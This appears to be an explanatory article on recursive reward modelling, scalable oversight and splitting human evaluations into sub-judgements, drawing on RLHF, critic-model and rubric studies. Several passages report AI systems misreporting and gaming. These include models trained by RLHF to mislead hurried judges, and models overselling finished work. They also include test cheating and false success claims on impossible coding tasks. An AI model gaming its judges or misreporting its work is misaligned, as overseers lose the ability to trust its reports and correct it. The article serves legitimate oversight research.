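# Recursive reward modelling and how task decomposition affects what human overseers can judge

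## Reward models and the outputs people cannot judge alone

Recursive reward modelling is a proposed way of training AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge by themselves. Other AI systems, trained with human feedback on simpler evaluation tasks, help a person judge the work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, introduced the idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It builds on reward modelling, a simpler method that became widely known through ChatGPT.

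### How a reward model learns from people

In reinforcement learning, an agent (any AI system that acts or produces outputs) tries something, receives a number for how good the result was, and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher numbers. In a video game, that number can be the score. There is no such score for how helpful an email is or how well a business is run, and people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to define it.

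Reward modelling uses a person's judgement in place of a reward formula. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had an overseer, the person whose judgement trains the AI, compare short segments of an agent's behaviour and say which was better. The agent's goal was to produce behaviour the overseer would prefer while asking for as few comparisons as possible.

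*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for training language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because people could never grade every answer.

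The usual version gives each answer a single score, $r$, and ties the scores to human choices with one formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

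Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so an unlikely choice moves the scores further than a likely one. The formula includes no measure of whether A is correct.

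### Why the method depends on the judge

Preference labels are opinions that people form under instructions and often in a hurry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. How much such mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or consistent.

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and one wrong answer that reads better. If overseers are merely careless and pick the wrong answer 30 times in 100, the best-fitting scores still rank the correct answer higher, by about 0.85. Careful judges would have produced a wider gap, but the ranking is correct. If the wrong answer's polish instead persuades overseers to pick it 73 times in 100, the best-fitting scores rank it higher by about 1. The reward model then fits the overseers' choices perfectly, and more labels from the same people would only make its estimate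 of their mistaken preference more precise. The agent is rewarded for errors that people consistently miss, so it learns to produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human judging. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the three-step procedure above. The model either solved programming problems or answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and all the tasks had known answers. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program, and they judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed.

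The model's wrong answers became more convincing after training. When the reward model was built from human judgements of the same passage task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% after. On programming tasks, the share rose by about 18 points. Some of the trained model's programs were faulty but passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

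The models were small by 2026 standards, and the time limits were tight. For programming, the team used no learned reward model and instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot had shown that people checked programs in roughly that way. The study shows that ordinary training can teach a model to get past its judges. It did not measure how strongly this happens in current systems, so its percentages should not be applied to them.

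One response is to remove the human judge from training. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer kind of training that developers use where an answer can be checked automatically, though plenty of work has no such check. This keeps human misjudgments out of the reward, but people may still struggle to judge the model's answers. Leike (2024) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, that when his team trained a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. They had 45 seconds per solution, so this result too is about hurried judges.

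### What makes an output hard to judge

Reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. The passage questions in the study by Wen and colleagues cast some doubt on this proposal. Those answers came with arguments, but after training the arguments sometimes rested on selective or invented evidence that the evaluators did not catch in three minutes.

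Even where the bet holds, "easier" may not be easy enough. Leike and colleagues list several reasons why people struggle to evaluate outcomes directly:

- The domain may be extremely technical, as with the raw instructions that a processor executes.
- It may be highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein.
- It may have very many dimensions, like the internal activity of a neural network.
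- The effects may arrive late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.
- Or the domain may simply be unfamiliar to people.

Large code changes written by AI can now combine several of these difficulties. An agent might edit dozens of files and report that the job is complete. The overseer did not write the code and may not see the consequences of a bad design choice for months. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complains that, in his own experience, current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

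*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own tests of their models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could tell that any claim of success was false because they knew no solution existed, but an overseer of ordinary work doesn't have that knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch. They are concerned about harder work, where training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

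### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier essay by Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

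People can judge many fuzzy tasks well. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule. The same is true of much ordinary writing, which is one reason training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. The difficulty arises with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed. Systematic flaws matter because, under the earlier formula, random disagreement among judges narrows the gap between good and bad answers, while a bias they share can reverse it.

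Experts can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, a luminiferous aether that was supposed to carry light. Experiment and new theory eventually corrected them. Training doesn't guarantee such a correction, because the agent learns from whatever people believe when they give the label. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), makes a related point about conceptual research, where the available check is often just people thinking about the work, which he calls a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

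The two kinds of task also overlap. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for faults, involves engineering, but a person or an AI system also has to decide which faults to look for and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. An overseer who checks only that the code ran will miss these decisions, and the conclusion depends on them.

### Helping the judge and splitting the judgement

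Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when an AI's work is too hard for people to judge unaided. The main alternative is to train on tasks that people can judge and hope that good behaviour carries over to the rest. Leike described a test of this alternative in which a small model, standing in for the human supervisor, taught a larger one that stood in for the powerful AI. The larger model outperformed its teacher on a range of language tasks but improved on it very little at predicting human preferences, which is what reward models do. Leike took this as some evidence that plain human feedback will not scale, while granting that people are not small models. The alternative also has a problem in principle, because confirming that good behaviour has carried over to a hard task requires someone who can judge that task.

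One way to improve the judgement itself is to help the overseer assess the whole output. The overseer still makes a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the entire output without a prescribed set of sub-questions, but has help such as an AI-written critique that points out possible flaws. This can help because a bug may take hours to find but only a minute to confirm once someone has pointed it out. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that critiques of this kind led people to find 50% more flaws in summaries.

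People can find more flaws and still reach the wrong verdict. In Leike's later experiment, people had to decide whether programs were correct without running them. Those with an AI critic did better on average, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. He expected that a stronger model might give a clearer result. We can't infer much about what a critic could do now from the models of 2024.

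The other remedy is decomposition, which replaces one hard judgement with a set of simpler questions and a rule for combining the answers. Each answer is called a sub-judgement, and combining them into a verdict is called recombination. An overseer who cannot tell whether a long research report is sound may still be able to tell whether a source supports a particular sentence, or whether a table adds up. OpenAI gave the example of judging a summary of an unfamiliar book, which takes a long time, so a model wrote chapter summaries for the judge to use instead. This saves time, but the judge then depends on the chapter summaries and may never learn what they leave out. OpenAI also warned that assistance can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

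In practice, people combine these remedies. Once an evaluation has been split into smaller questions, an AI can answer some of them or criticise a person's answers. A person can also read all the sub-judgements and then give an overall verdict. Leike and colleagues count solving sub-problems that the user has separated out as one form of assistance, along with summarising data and supplying background information. They also require any split to be exhaustive. If no question covers some aspect of the output that matters, the agent is not rewarded for getting that aspect right and may change it in any way.

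Decomposition is appealing and resembles how people mark examinations and inspect buildings, but a fuzzy judgement does not always break into crisp ones. For example, how much a particular experiment tells us about a system's behaviour in general is a smaller question than whether the system is safe, yet experts may still disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, though they consider how far that holds for the research they have in mind an open question. They also doubt that existing methods can recombine answers whose errors are linked.

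The case for decomposition therefore depends on questions that common sense does not settle. Do people who judge the pieces reach better verdicts than people who judge the whole, and on what kinds of work? How small should the pieces be, and how should overseers combine their verdicts on them when those verdicts conflict? Will two sensible people who split the same problem differently reach the same verdict? An AI trained against a split will learn to satisfy the questions in it, which may or may not mean doing the work well. And if every split gives more weight to some considerations than to others, can any split work across different problems without favouring some answers in advance?

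## How recursive reward modelling works

Recursive reward modelling uses each trained agent to help people judge the work of a more capable agent as it is trained.

### The procedure

Leike and colleagues number the agents $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on. The first, $A_1$, learns through ordinary reward modelling, from an overseer who has no help. Every later agent, $A_k$, learns like this:

1. $A_k$ produces outputs, for example two drafts of a report.
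2. The previous agent, $A_{k-1}$, examines the drafts and gives the overseer something to work with, such as a summary or a list of suspected errors.
3. The overseer uses this material to decide which draft is better.
4. A new reward model learns to predict the overseer's decisions.
5. $A_k$ trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Each round uses a trained helper and some hours of human judgement to produce a new reward model and a new agent. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but the overseer now chooses after seeing the helper's material, so the reward model also learns any mistakes the helper consistently leads the overseer to make.

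$A_{k-1}$ learns to help people evaluate $A_k$'s work, so in a chain of three agents the first two are helpers and only the third does the work people originally wanted. A helper can summarise, supply background and solve sub-problems. It might also interpret the internal workings of $A_k$, which could reveal something to the overseer that the output does not show.

The helper's job must be simpler and narrower than $A_k$'s, because somebody has to train the helper too. If checking a report were as hard as writing one, and the checks were as hard to judge as the report, the overseer would find the helper as hard to judge as the writer. Adding a second helper to assist with the first would raise the same problem. The jobs must get easier at each level down the chain until a person can judge one alone.

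Leike and colleagues describe training the agents one after another because that is easier to follow, but they think joint training may work better in practice. A helper trained only on human-written reports could miss faults peculiar to AI-written ones. Joint training would expose it to those faults as they appeared. The agents could even be copies of one model in different roles.

As the chain grows, the overseer leaves more of the detailed evaluation to helpers. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager judges only the people who report to them. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow along the chain, and present the method as a research direction that may fail.

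### A fantasy novel, judged with help

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging novels takes a long time. OpenAI estimated that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback. If a novel takes ten hours to read, comparing two drafts takes twenty, so 20,000 hours would be enough for only 1,000 comparisons.

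At the first level, developers train the assistant, $A_1$, to do jobs such as summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than a novel, and Leike and colleagues think most educated people could do it. They say only that the assistant also learns these jobs through reward modelling. Overseers could, for example, choose between AI-written plot summaries of novels they already know. Someone who has read a book once can judge dozens of summaries of it, and an overseer may need to read only a few pages to judge a comment on the prose.

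At the second level, $A_2$ writes two drafts of a novel. For each draft, $A_1$ supplies a plot summary, a list of language errors, and notes on the characters and prose. The overseer reads this material, perhaps with a chapter or two, and picks a draft. If that takes two hours instead of twenty, 20,000 hours is enough for 10,000 comparisons. A second reward model learns from these choices and provides the reward for training $A_2$.

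The overseer now knows each book mainly through the assistant's account of it. If $A_1$ tends to leave contradictions out of its plot summaries, the overseer will rate a book full of contradictions as highly as a coherent one. Developers could guard against this by grading the summaries more carefully. If that took too long, they could add a level underneath, such as an agent that summarises single chapters for the people who grade whole-book summaries.

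Leike and colleagues' other example, an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, is a harder case. Its helper would check that the experiments were done correctly and that the paper reports them accurately, and would also assess whether the work is interesting and new. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers do this routinely. But an overseer who wants to check the helper's claim that a result is new may have to read much of the field, so the helper's report may not be easier to judge than the paper.

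### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it, where "easier" can mean several things, including taking less labour or fewer insights. The recursion also needs a second assumption, that evaluating the helper's work is simpler than evaluating the original work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues state this directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

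A problem from computer science shows the strength and limits of the first assumption. The problem is to decide whether a map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. With known methods, finding such a route can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption.

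The map also shows that their remedy for yes-or-no questions, asking for an explanation, works much better for one answer than for the other. If the answer is "yes", the route itself is an ideal explanation. If the answer is "no", an explanation is harder to give, because nobody has found a general way to write a short, easily checked proof that a map has no such route. Many claims that overseers care about resemble the "no", such as the claim that a program has no security hole or that a plan has no serious side effect. An agent can list the places it looked, but the overseer cannot confirm from the list that nothing is wrong elsewhere.

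Saunders and colleagues accept that no simpler form of help may exist for some tasks, such as evaluating a proposal for solving climate change. The evaluation may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. In that case the evaluation is circular, and adding more helpers doesn't fix it.

### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues also use an analogy from logic, which they take from earlier work on AI debate, to suggest how much the recursion could achieve. Ordinary reward modelling resembles a statement with one quantifier:

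$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

This reads "there is an $x$ such that $\varphi(x)$ is true". The agent proposes $x$, and the overseer checks whether $\varphi$ holds for it. With one helper, the statement gains a second quantifier:

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

The claim that some plan survives every objection can be written as "There is an $x$ such that, for all $y$, $\varphi(x, y)$ is true," where $x$ is a plan, $y$ is an objection, and $\varphi(x, y)$ means that the plan survives the objection. $A_2$ proposes a plan, $A_1$ raises the most damaging objection it can find, and the overseer decides whether the plan survives. If $A_1$ always finds the most damaging objection, a plan that survives it would survive all the others, so the overseer could check one objection instead of, say, a thousand.

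A third agent would add a third quantifier, giving the statement "there is a plan such that, for every objection, there is an adequate reply." Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which they take to suggest that the recursion could cover a very wide range of tasks. This suggestion is weakened by the fact that being able to write a statement in this form does not give anyone a way to find out whether it is true.

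The analogy also assumes an overseer who never makes mistakes and agents that play perfectly. In practice, training rewards plans that overseers *believe* survive the objections that $A_1$ *happens to find*. Suppose $A_1$ finds the fatal objection to a bad plan 80% of the time, and the overseer then recognises it as fatal 90% of the time. The plan fails 72% of the time and passes the other 28%. These figures would change during training, because $A_2$ earns more reward when the flaws in its bad plans are harder to find or recognise. If $A_1$'s reward depends on persuading the overseer that a plan has failed, it may learn to raise false objections to good plans.

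The "for all $y$" condition also fits some kinds of help better than others. It requires checking the worst case, which is what a critic looks for. It describes a plot summary less well, because a summary doesn't raise an objection, and reading a good one doesn't rule out anything in particular about the novel.

### How it differs from iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a closely related idea. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person answer a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones and passing those to copies of the agent. The person combines the replies into an answer, and the agent learns to predict that answer directly. At first the agent's replies are random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. Once the agent has learned to answer those, the person can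 combine its replies to answer slightly harder questions, which the agent then learns to answer too.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The person might split it into smaller questions about Denmark's population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them, then work out an estimate from the answers. Recursive reward modelling splits only the evaluation of the answer. The agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the overseer judges the result, perhaps after asking a helper to check the population figure.

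The two methods also train the agent differently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who answers questions with that model's help. An agent trained this way learns to match the answers the person and the model would give together. An agent trained on reward learns to get a high score, so it can find better solutions but can also exploit errors in the judging. Leike and colleagues expect imitating expert reasoning to produce more interpretable and trustworthy agents, though they suspect it may not be economically competitive.

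All the same, they call their method an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. This is reasonable if "iterated amplification" means any procedure that alternates between using agents to extend what a person can do and training a new agent on the result. Christiano and colleagues also use the term broadly. They suspect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the person working with copies of the agent, then train the agent to maximise it, which would make the two methods very similar.

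In their own, much simpler experiments, they trained agents on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and a fixed algorithm split the problems in place of a person. These agents learned almost as quickly as agents given the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that repeated training on combined answers can work when the splits are good. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

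### Experiments with AI critics

Most experiments on recursive reward modelling have tested whether people judge better with one level of AI assistance. OpenAI's work on critic models is the clearest example.

Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. The model learned from examples written by people, without a reward model. Labellers then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, with no time limit, either alone or with up to eight AI-written critiques.

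OpenAI reported that labellers in this experiment found 50% more flaws with the help of critiques, but some might simply have accepted bad suggestions. To test for this, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The summary writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws that labellers reported without help and 71% of those reported with help. The critiques therefore led people to more real problems without noticeably increasing the share of false ones. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took them about ten minutes at most.

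Recursive reward modelling needs judging the helper to be easier than judging the work, but the same study gives some reason to doubt that it is. Labellers comparing critiques agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. This evidence is limited because labellers can agree and still be wrong, and because summaries are fairly easy to judge anyway.

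The model also seemed to detect more problems than it could explain. The team compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries, one based on the model's own ratings and the other on how serious the flaws described in its critiques seemed to people. The ratings led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On some artificial tasks, including addition, the critiques worked better. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

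McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, came closer to the procedure that Leike and colleagues describe. They used a reward model to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

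On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. But CriticGPT raised trivial or imaginary problems more often than the human reviewers did. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the resulting reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer such problems than CriticGPT's own.

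The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique beside them, and in 24% of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered its rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because people re-examined only the answers it had flagged, but it does show that a critic can direct attention to answers that deserve a second look.

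Contractors agreed with each other less when they ranked critiques of code without inserted bugs, and critics trained only on those rankings performed much worse in automated tests. So people found it hard to train a critic well unless they already knew what was wrong with the code. Inserting bugs solves this problem, but the critic then trains mainly on bugs that differ from the ones AI systems produce naturally.

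Neither study trained a new model on the assisted judgements, which would have completed the second level. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, because testing this was too expensive. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile. OpenAI had earlier trained a book-summarising system on split-up tasks, and Saunders and colleagues count that system as a variant of recursive reward modelling.

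### Critiques of critiques

A longer chain helps only if judging a judgement is easier than making it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (This is not the Wen team that studied misleading outputs.) They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered unaided. Others saw two people's answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants saw two of those critiques as well as the original answers, and so on.

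Accuracy rose at each stage. In mathematics it went from 66% for unaided answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. In Chinese reading, the average time also fell, from about 18 minutes to 10. But people at later stages could draw on more of other people's work, so the team compared them with majority votes that used about the same total effort. Critiques of critiques had an advantage over the best such vote of about 4 percentage points in mathematics and less than 2 in three other subjects, but no advantage in Chinese reading. With 64 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 1.6 points. A third order of critique, tested in two subjects, beat voting by about 3 and 4 points.

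The team then replaced the human answers and critiques with ones from two AI models, on questions that were too hard for most participants. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5, a language model family that is weak by 2026 standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the combinations they tested.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judges AI answers | Person judges AI critiques | Person judges AI critiques of critiques |
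|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44 | 46 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, smaller model | 34 | 52 | 59 | 67 | 64 |

People who judged AI answers did better than people alone or the model alone, which is encouraging for the first level of help. Adding critiques helped a little in mathematics and more in English. In all three cases, the next level lowered accuracy slightly. These drops may be noise, but they don't support the hope that each further level makes judgement easier.

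This experiment tests the assumption behind recursive reward modelling without doing the training. The model did not learn from people's verdicts on its critiques, and nobody used those verdicts to train a stronger model. Trained critics might do better at the third level. They might also learn to write critiques that are wrong but convince people, which an experiment without training cannot detect.

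### Use by AI companies

In 2022, OpenAI said its main direction for AI-assisted evaluation was based on recursive reward modelling. Besides its book summariser and critics, it had trained a model that searched the web for quotations and links to help people check facts. It still relied mainly on ordinary human feedback to align the models it released.

Four years later, there is little public evidence that companies have gone further. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this remark in passing about scalable oversight in general, and a company could be using AI critics to help its labellers without disclosing it.

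Companies use AI to check AI-written work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He says Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews are among the safeguards on AI-written code and people step in only by exception. Like recursive reward modelling, this arrangement uses AI to help evaluate AI work, but it can run without a person judging each result, and the reviews need not train the next agent.

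## Ways to split a judgement, and how finely

A helper that summarises a plot or checks a calculation does one piece of an evaluation, and somebody has to choose the pieces. Formally, a decomposition consists of sub-questions $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_k$ and a combining rule $g$. If $a_i$ is the answer to question $q_i$, the verdict is

$$V = g(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k)$$

A split includes both the questions and the rule for combining their answers into a verdict. If a judge answers "yes" to nine questions out of ten, the work fails under a rule that requires ten "yes" answers but passes under one that requires 80%. A holistic judgement is the case $k = 1$, where the only answer is the verdict.

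### Five ways to split one report

Suppose an overseer must decide whether a report of a drug trial is sound. In this invented trial, researchers randomly assigned 300 people with frequent migraines to take either a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 150 people in each group. The report concludes that the drug works and that patients tolerate it well.

The report has three faults. The main outcome is the number of migraine days per month in the methods section, but pain severity in the results section. The report omits that 30 people on the drug dropped out, mostly because of nausea. It also compares the drug only with a placebo, although a cheap and effective treatment already exists and doctors want to know whether the new drug is better.

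The overseer could split the report by part, with one judge reading the methods, for example, and another the results. Each judge has only a few pages and can read them closely. But no judge can see a contradiction between parts, such as the change in the main outcome. The methods section describes a reasonable plan, and the results section gives a reasonable account of pain severity.

A split by aspect gives every judge the whole report and one thing to look for, such as how the researchers measured outcomes or handled missing data. The judge who looks at outcomes would compare the methods with the results and could catch the change. Medical reviewers use a split of this kind, called RoB 2, to assess the risk of bias in trials. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) describes it as 22 standard questions in five areas,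 with a fixed procedure that turns the answers into an overall rating. A split by aspect misses any aspect that is not on the list. If no question concerns side effects, a judge may notice the nausea but have nowhere to record it.

The overseer could also turn the report into short factual claims, such as "150 people received the drug", and have judges check each one against the trial's records. This would catch an invented number but not the missing dropouts, because the report makes no claim about them and can mislead even if everything it does claim is true. The overseer could instead list facts from the records and check whether the report includes them, but then somebody has to decide which facts a fair report would need.

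When a judgement is split by step of the argument, the judge sees some premises and a conclusion, and decides whether the conclusion follows. Suppose a drug trial is used to argue that random assignment made the two groups similar, the group on the drug ended with less pain, and the difference was too large to be chance, so the drug reduced pain. Each step holds, though the judge might object to a further step from "reduced pain" to "works for migraine". Comparing the drug with a placebo doesn't answer the question doctors were asking, but this doesn't make any of the steps wrong, so a judge who checks one step at a time has no reason to notice.

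The last option is to split by challenge. A critic names one flaw, such as a changed main outcome, and points to the two passages that show it. The judge decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and may need to read only two paragraphs. This split could expose any of the three faults, including the dropouts if the critic has access to the trial's records. But flaws the critic doesn't raise have no effect on the verdict, and rejecting one challenge gives little evidence about flaws nobody mentioned.

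Overseers can combine these methods, for instance by splitting a report by aspect and then inviting challenges on each aspect. The methods partly cover each other's gaps, but combining them creates more questions to answer.

### What a good split needs

Leike and colleagues require a split to be exhaustive, and they hope to use recursive reward modelling itself to achieve this. One agent would propose a way to split the evaluation, and another would name aspects that the proposal omits. In the drug trial, the second agent might point out that no question covers side effects. Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a proposed split by later real-world results. Neither check guarantees an exhaustive split, because the second agent can also overlook an aspect, real-world results may arrive late, and any fixed set of questions has formal limits.

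The judge must also be able to answer the questions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad criterion, which awards ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". Two judges could agree about everything in the summary and still award different scores. The guide recommends anchoring such words with examples, thresholds or a rule for what counts. It also warns against combining several requirements in one criterion, because a judge then has no consistent way to score work that meets only some of them.

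The format of the judge's answer also matters. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between AI judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no grades than when partial credit was also allowed, on a measure that weights each possible grade equally. Some of that gain arises because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. The more capable of its two AI judges was less accurate with scores in all four settings, while the weaker one was usually more accurate with them. Accuracy was measured against a vote among three stronger AI models, so the study does not show which format brings a judge closer to people.

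The questions also need to be reasonably independent. If judges mark the drug report down for its dropouts under "missing data", "side effects" and "similarity of the groups", averaging the scores counts one fault three times. One answer can also influence the next. *Multi-Crit* (2025) notes that a language model giving all its verdicts in a single pass writes them one after another, which makes it more likely to favour the same response on every criterion.

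Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured a similar effect in *Judged in Company*. They had five small AI models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then judge them again after the items were shuffled into new batches. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed, even though overall accuracy was close to what the models achieved on one item at a time. Similar overall accuracy can therefore hide many changes in individual decisions. The batches contained separate items, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judging one item on several criteria.

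Finally, the judge needs enough context. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a factual claim to be indivisible, worth checking, and complete enough to be unambiguous. A judge can't check "It reduced them by two days" without knowing what "it" and "them" refer to.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* project explored whether people can solve hard problems through small contributions from individuals who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can use 100 fast assistants, each equally able and also limited to 15 minutes. The person can achieve far more this way, provided that each assistant can do a useful task from a short description of it. This requirement limits how finely the question can be split.

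Judging drug trials seems to fit this arrangement badly. Akinwande and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had answered the RoB 2 questions for published trials. The experts cited a single supporting paragraph for only 13% of their answers and drew on the whole study for the rest. So even when a question is narrow, a judge given only one paragraph would often lack the evidence the experts used.

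### Fixed and adaptive splits

A fixed split lists all its questions before the judge sees the work. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that research questions on the web, uses fixed splits. Each of its 130 tasks has a tree-shaped rubric with yes-or-no checks at the ends of the branches. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. When a task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the AI judge skips the email check if the answer names the wrong paper. The results of earlier checks can therefore remove questions but cannot add any.

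In an adaptive split, the overseer chooses later questions after seeing earlier answers. An overseer who learns that 30 people left a drug trial can ask why they left, then whether the result would hold if the analysis included them, even if nobody foresaw the problem. In iterated amplification, the person who splits a question can likewise ask more questions after reading the replies.

People can inspect a fixed split in advance and hold every report to the same standard. With an adaptive split, two equally good reports may be judged on different questions, and the verdict depends more on the questioner's skill. Fixed splits suit work whose possible faults are already well known. This may be why the judges in *Mind2Web 2* had a correctness rate of 99% when people checked them. *Mind2Web 2* uses tasks with objective criteria that a judge can verify from the answer and the web pages it cites.

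The overseer, a specialist or an AI system can decide how to split a judgement. For *Mind2Web 2*, AI wrote a first version of each judging program, including its rubric, and people corrected it in two stages. Creating the tasks and their judging programs still took at least 1,000 hours of human work. Letting the evaluated agent write the questions would take less human work, but the agent could leave out questions that its work would fail.

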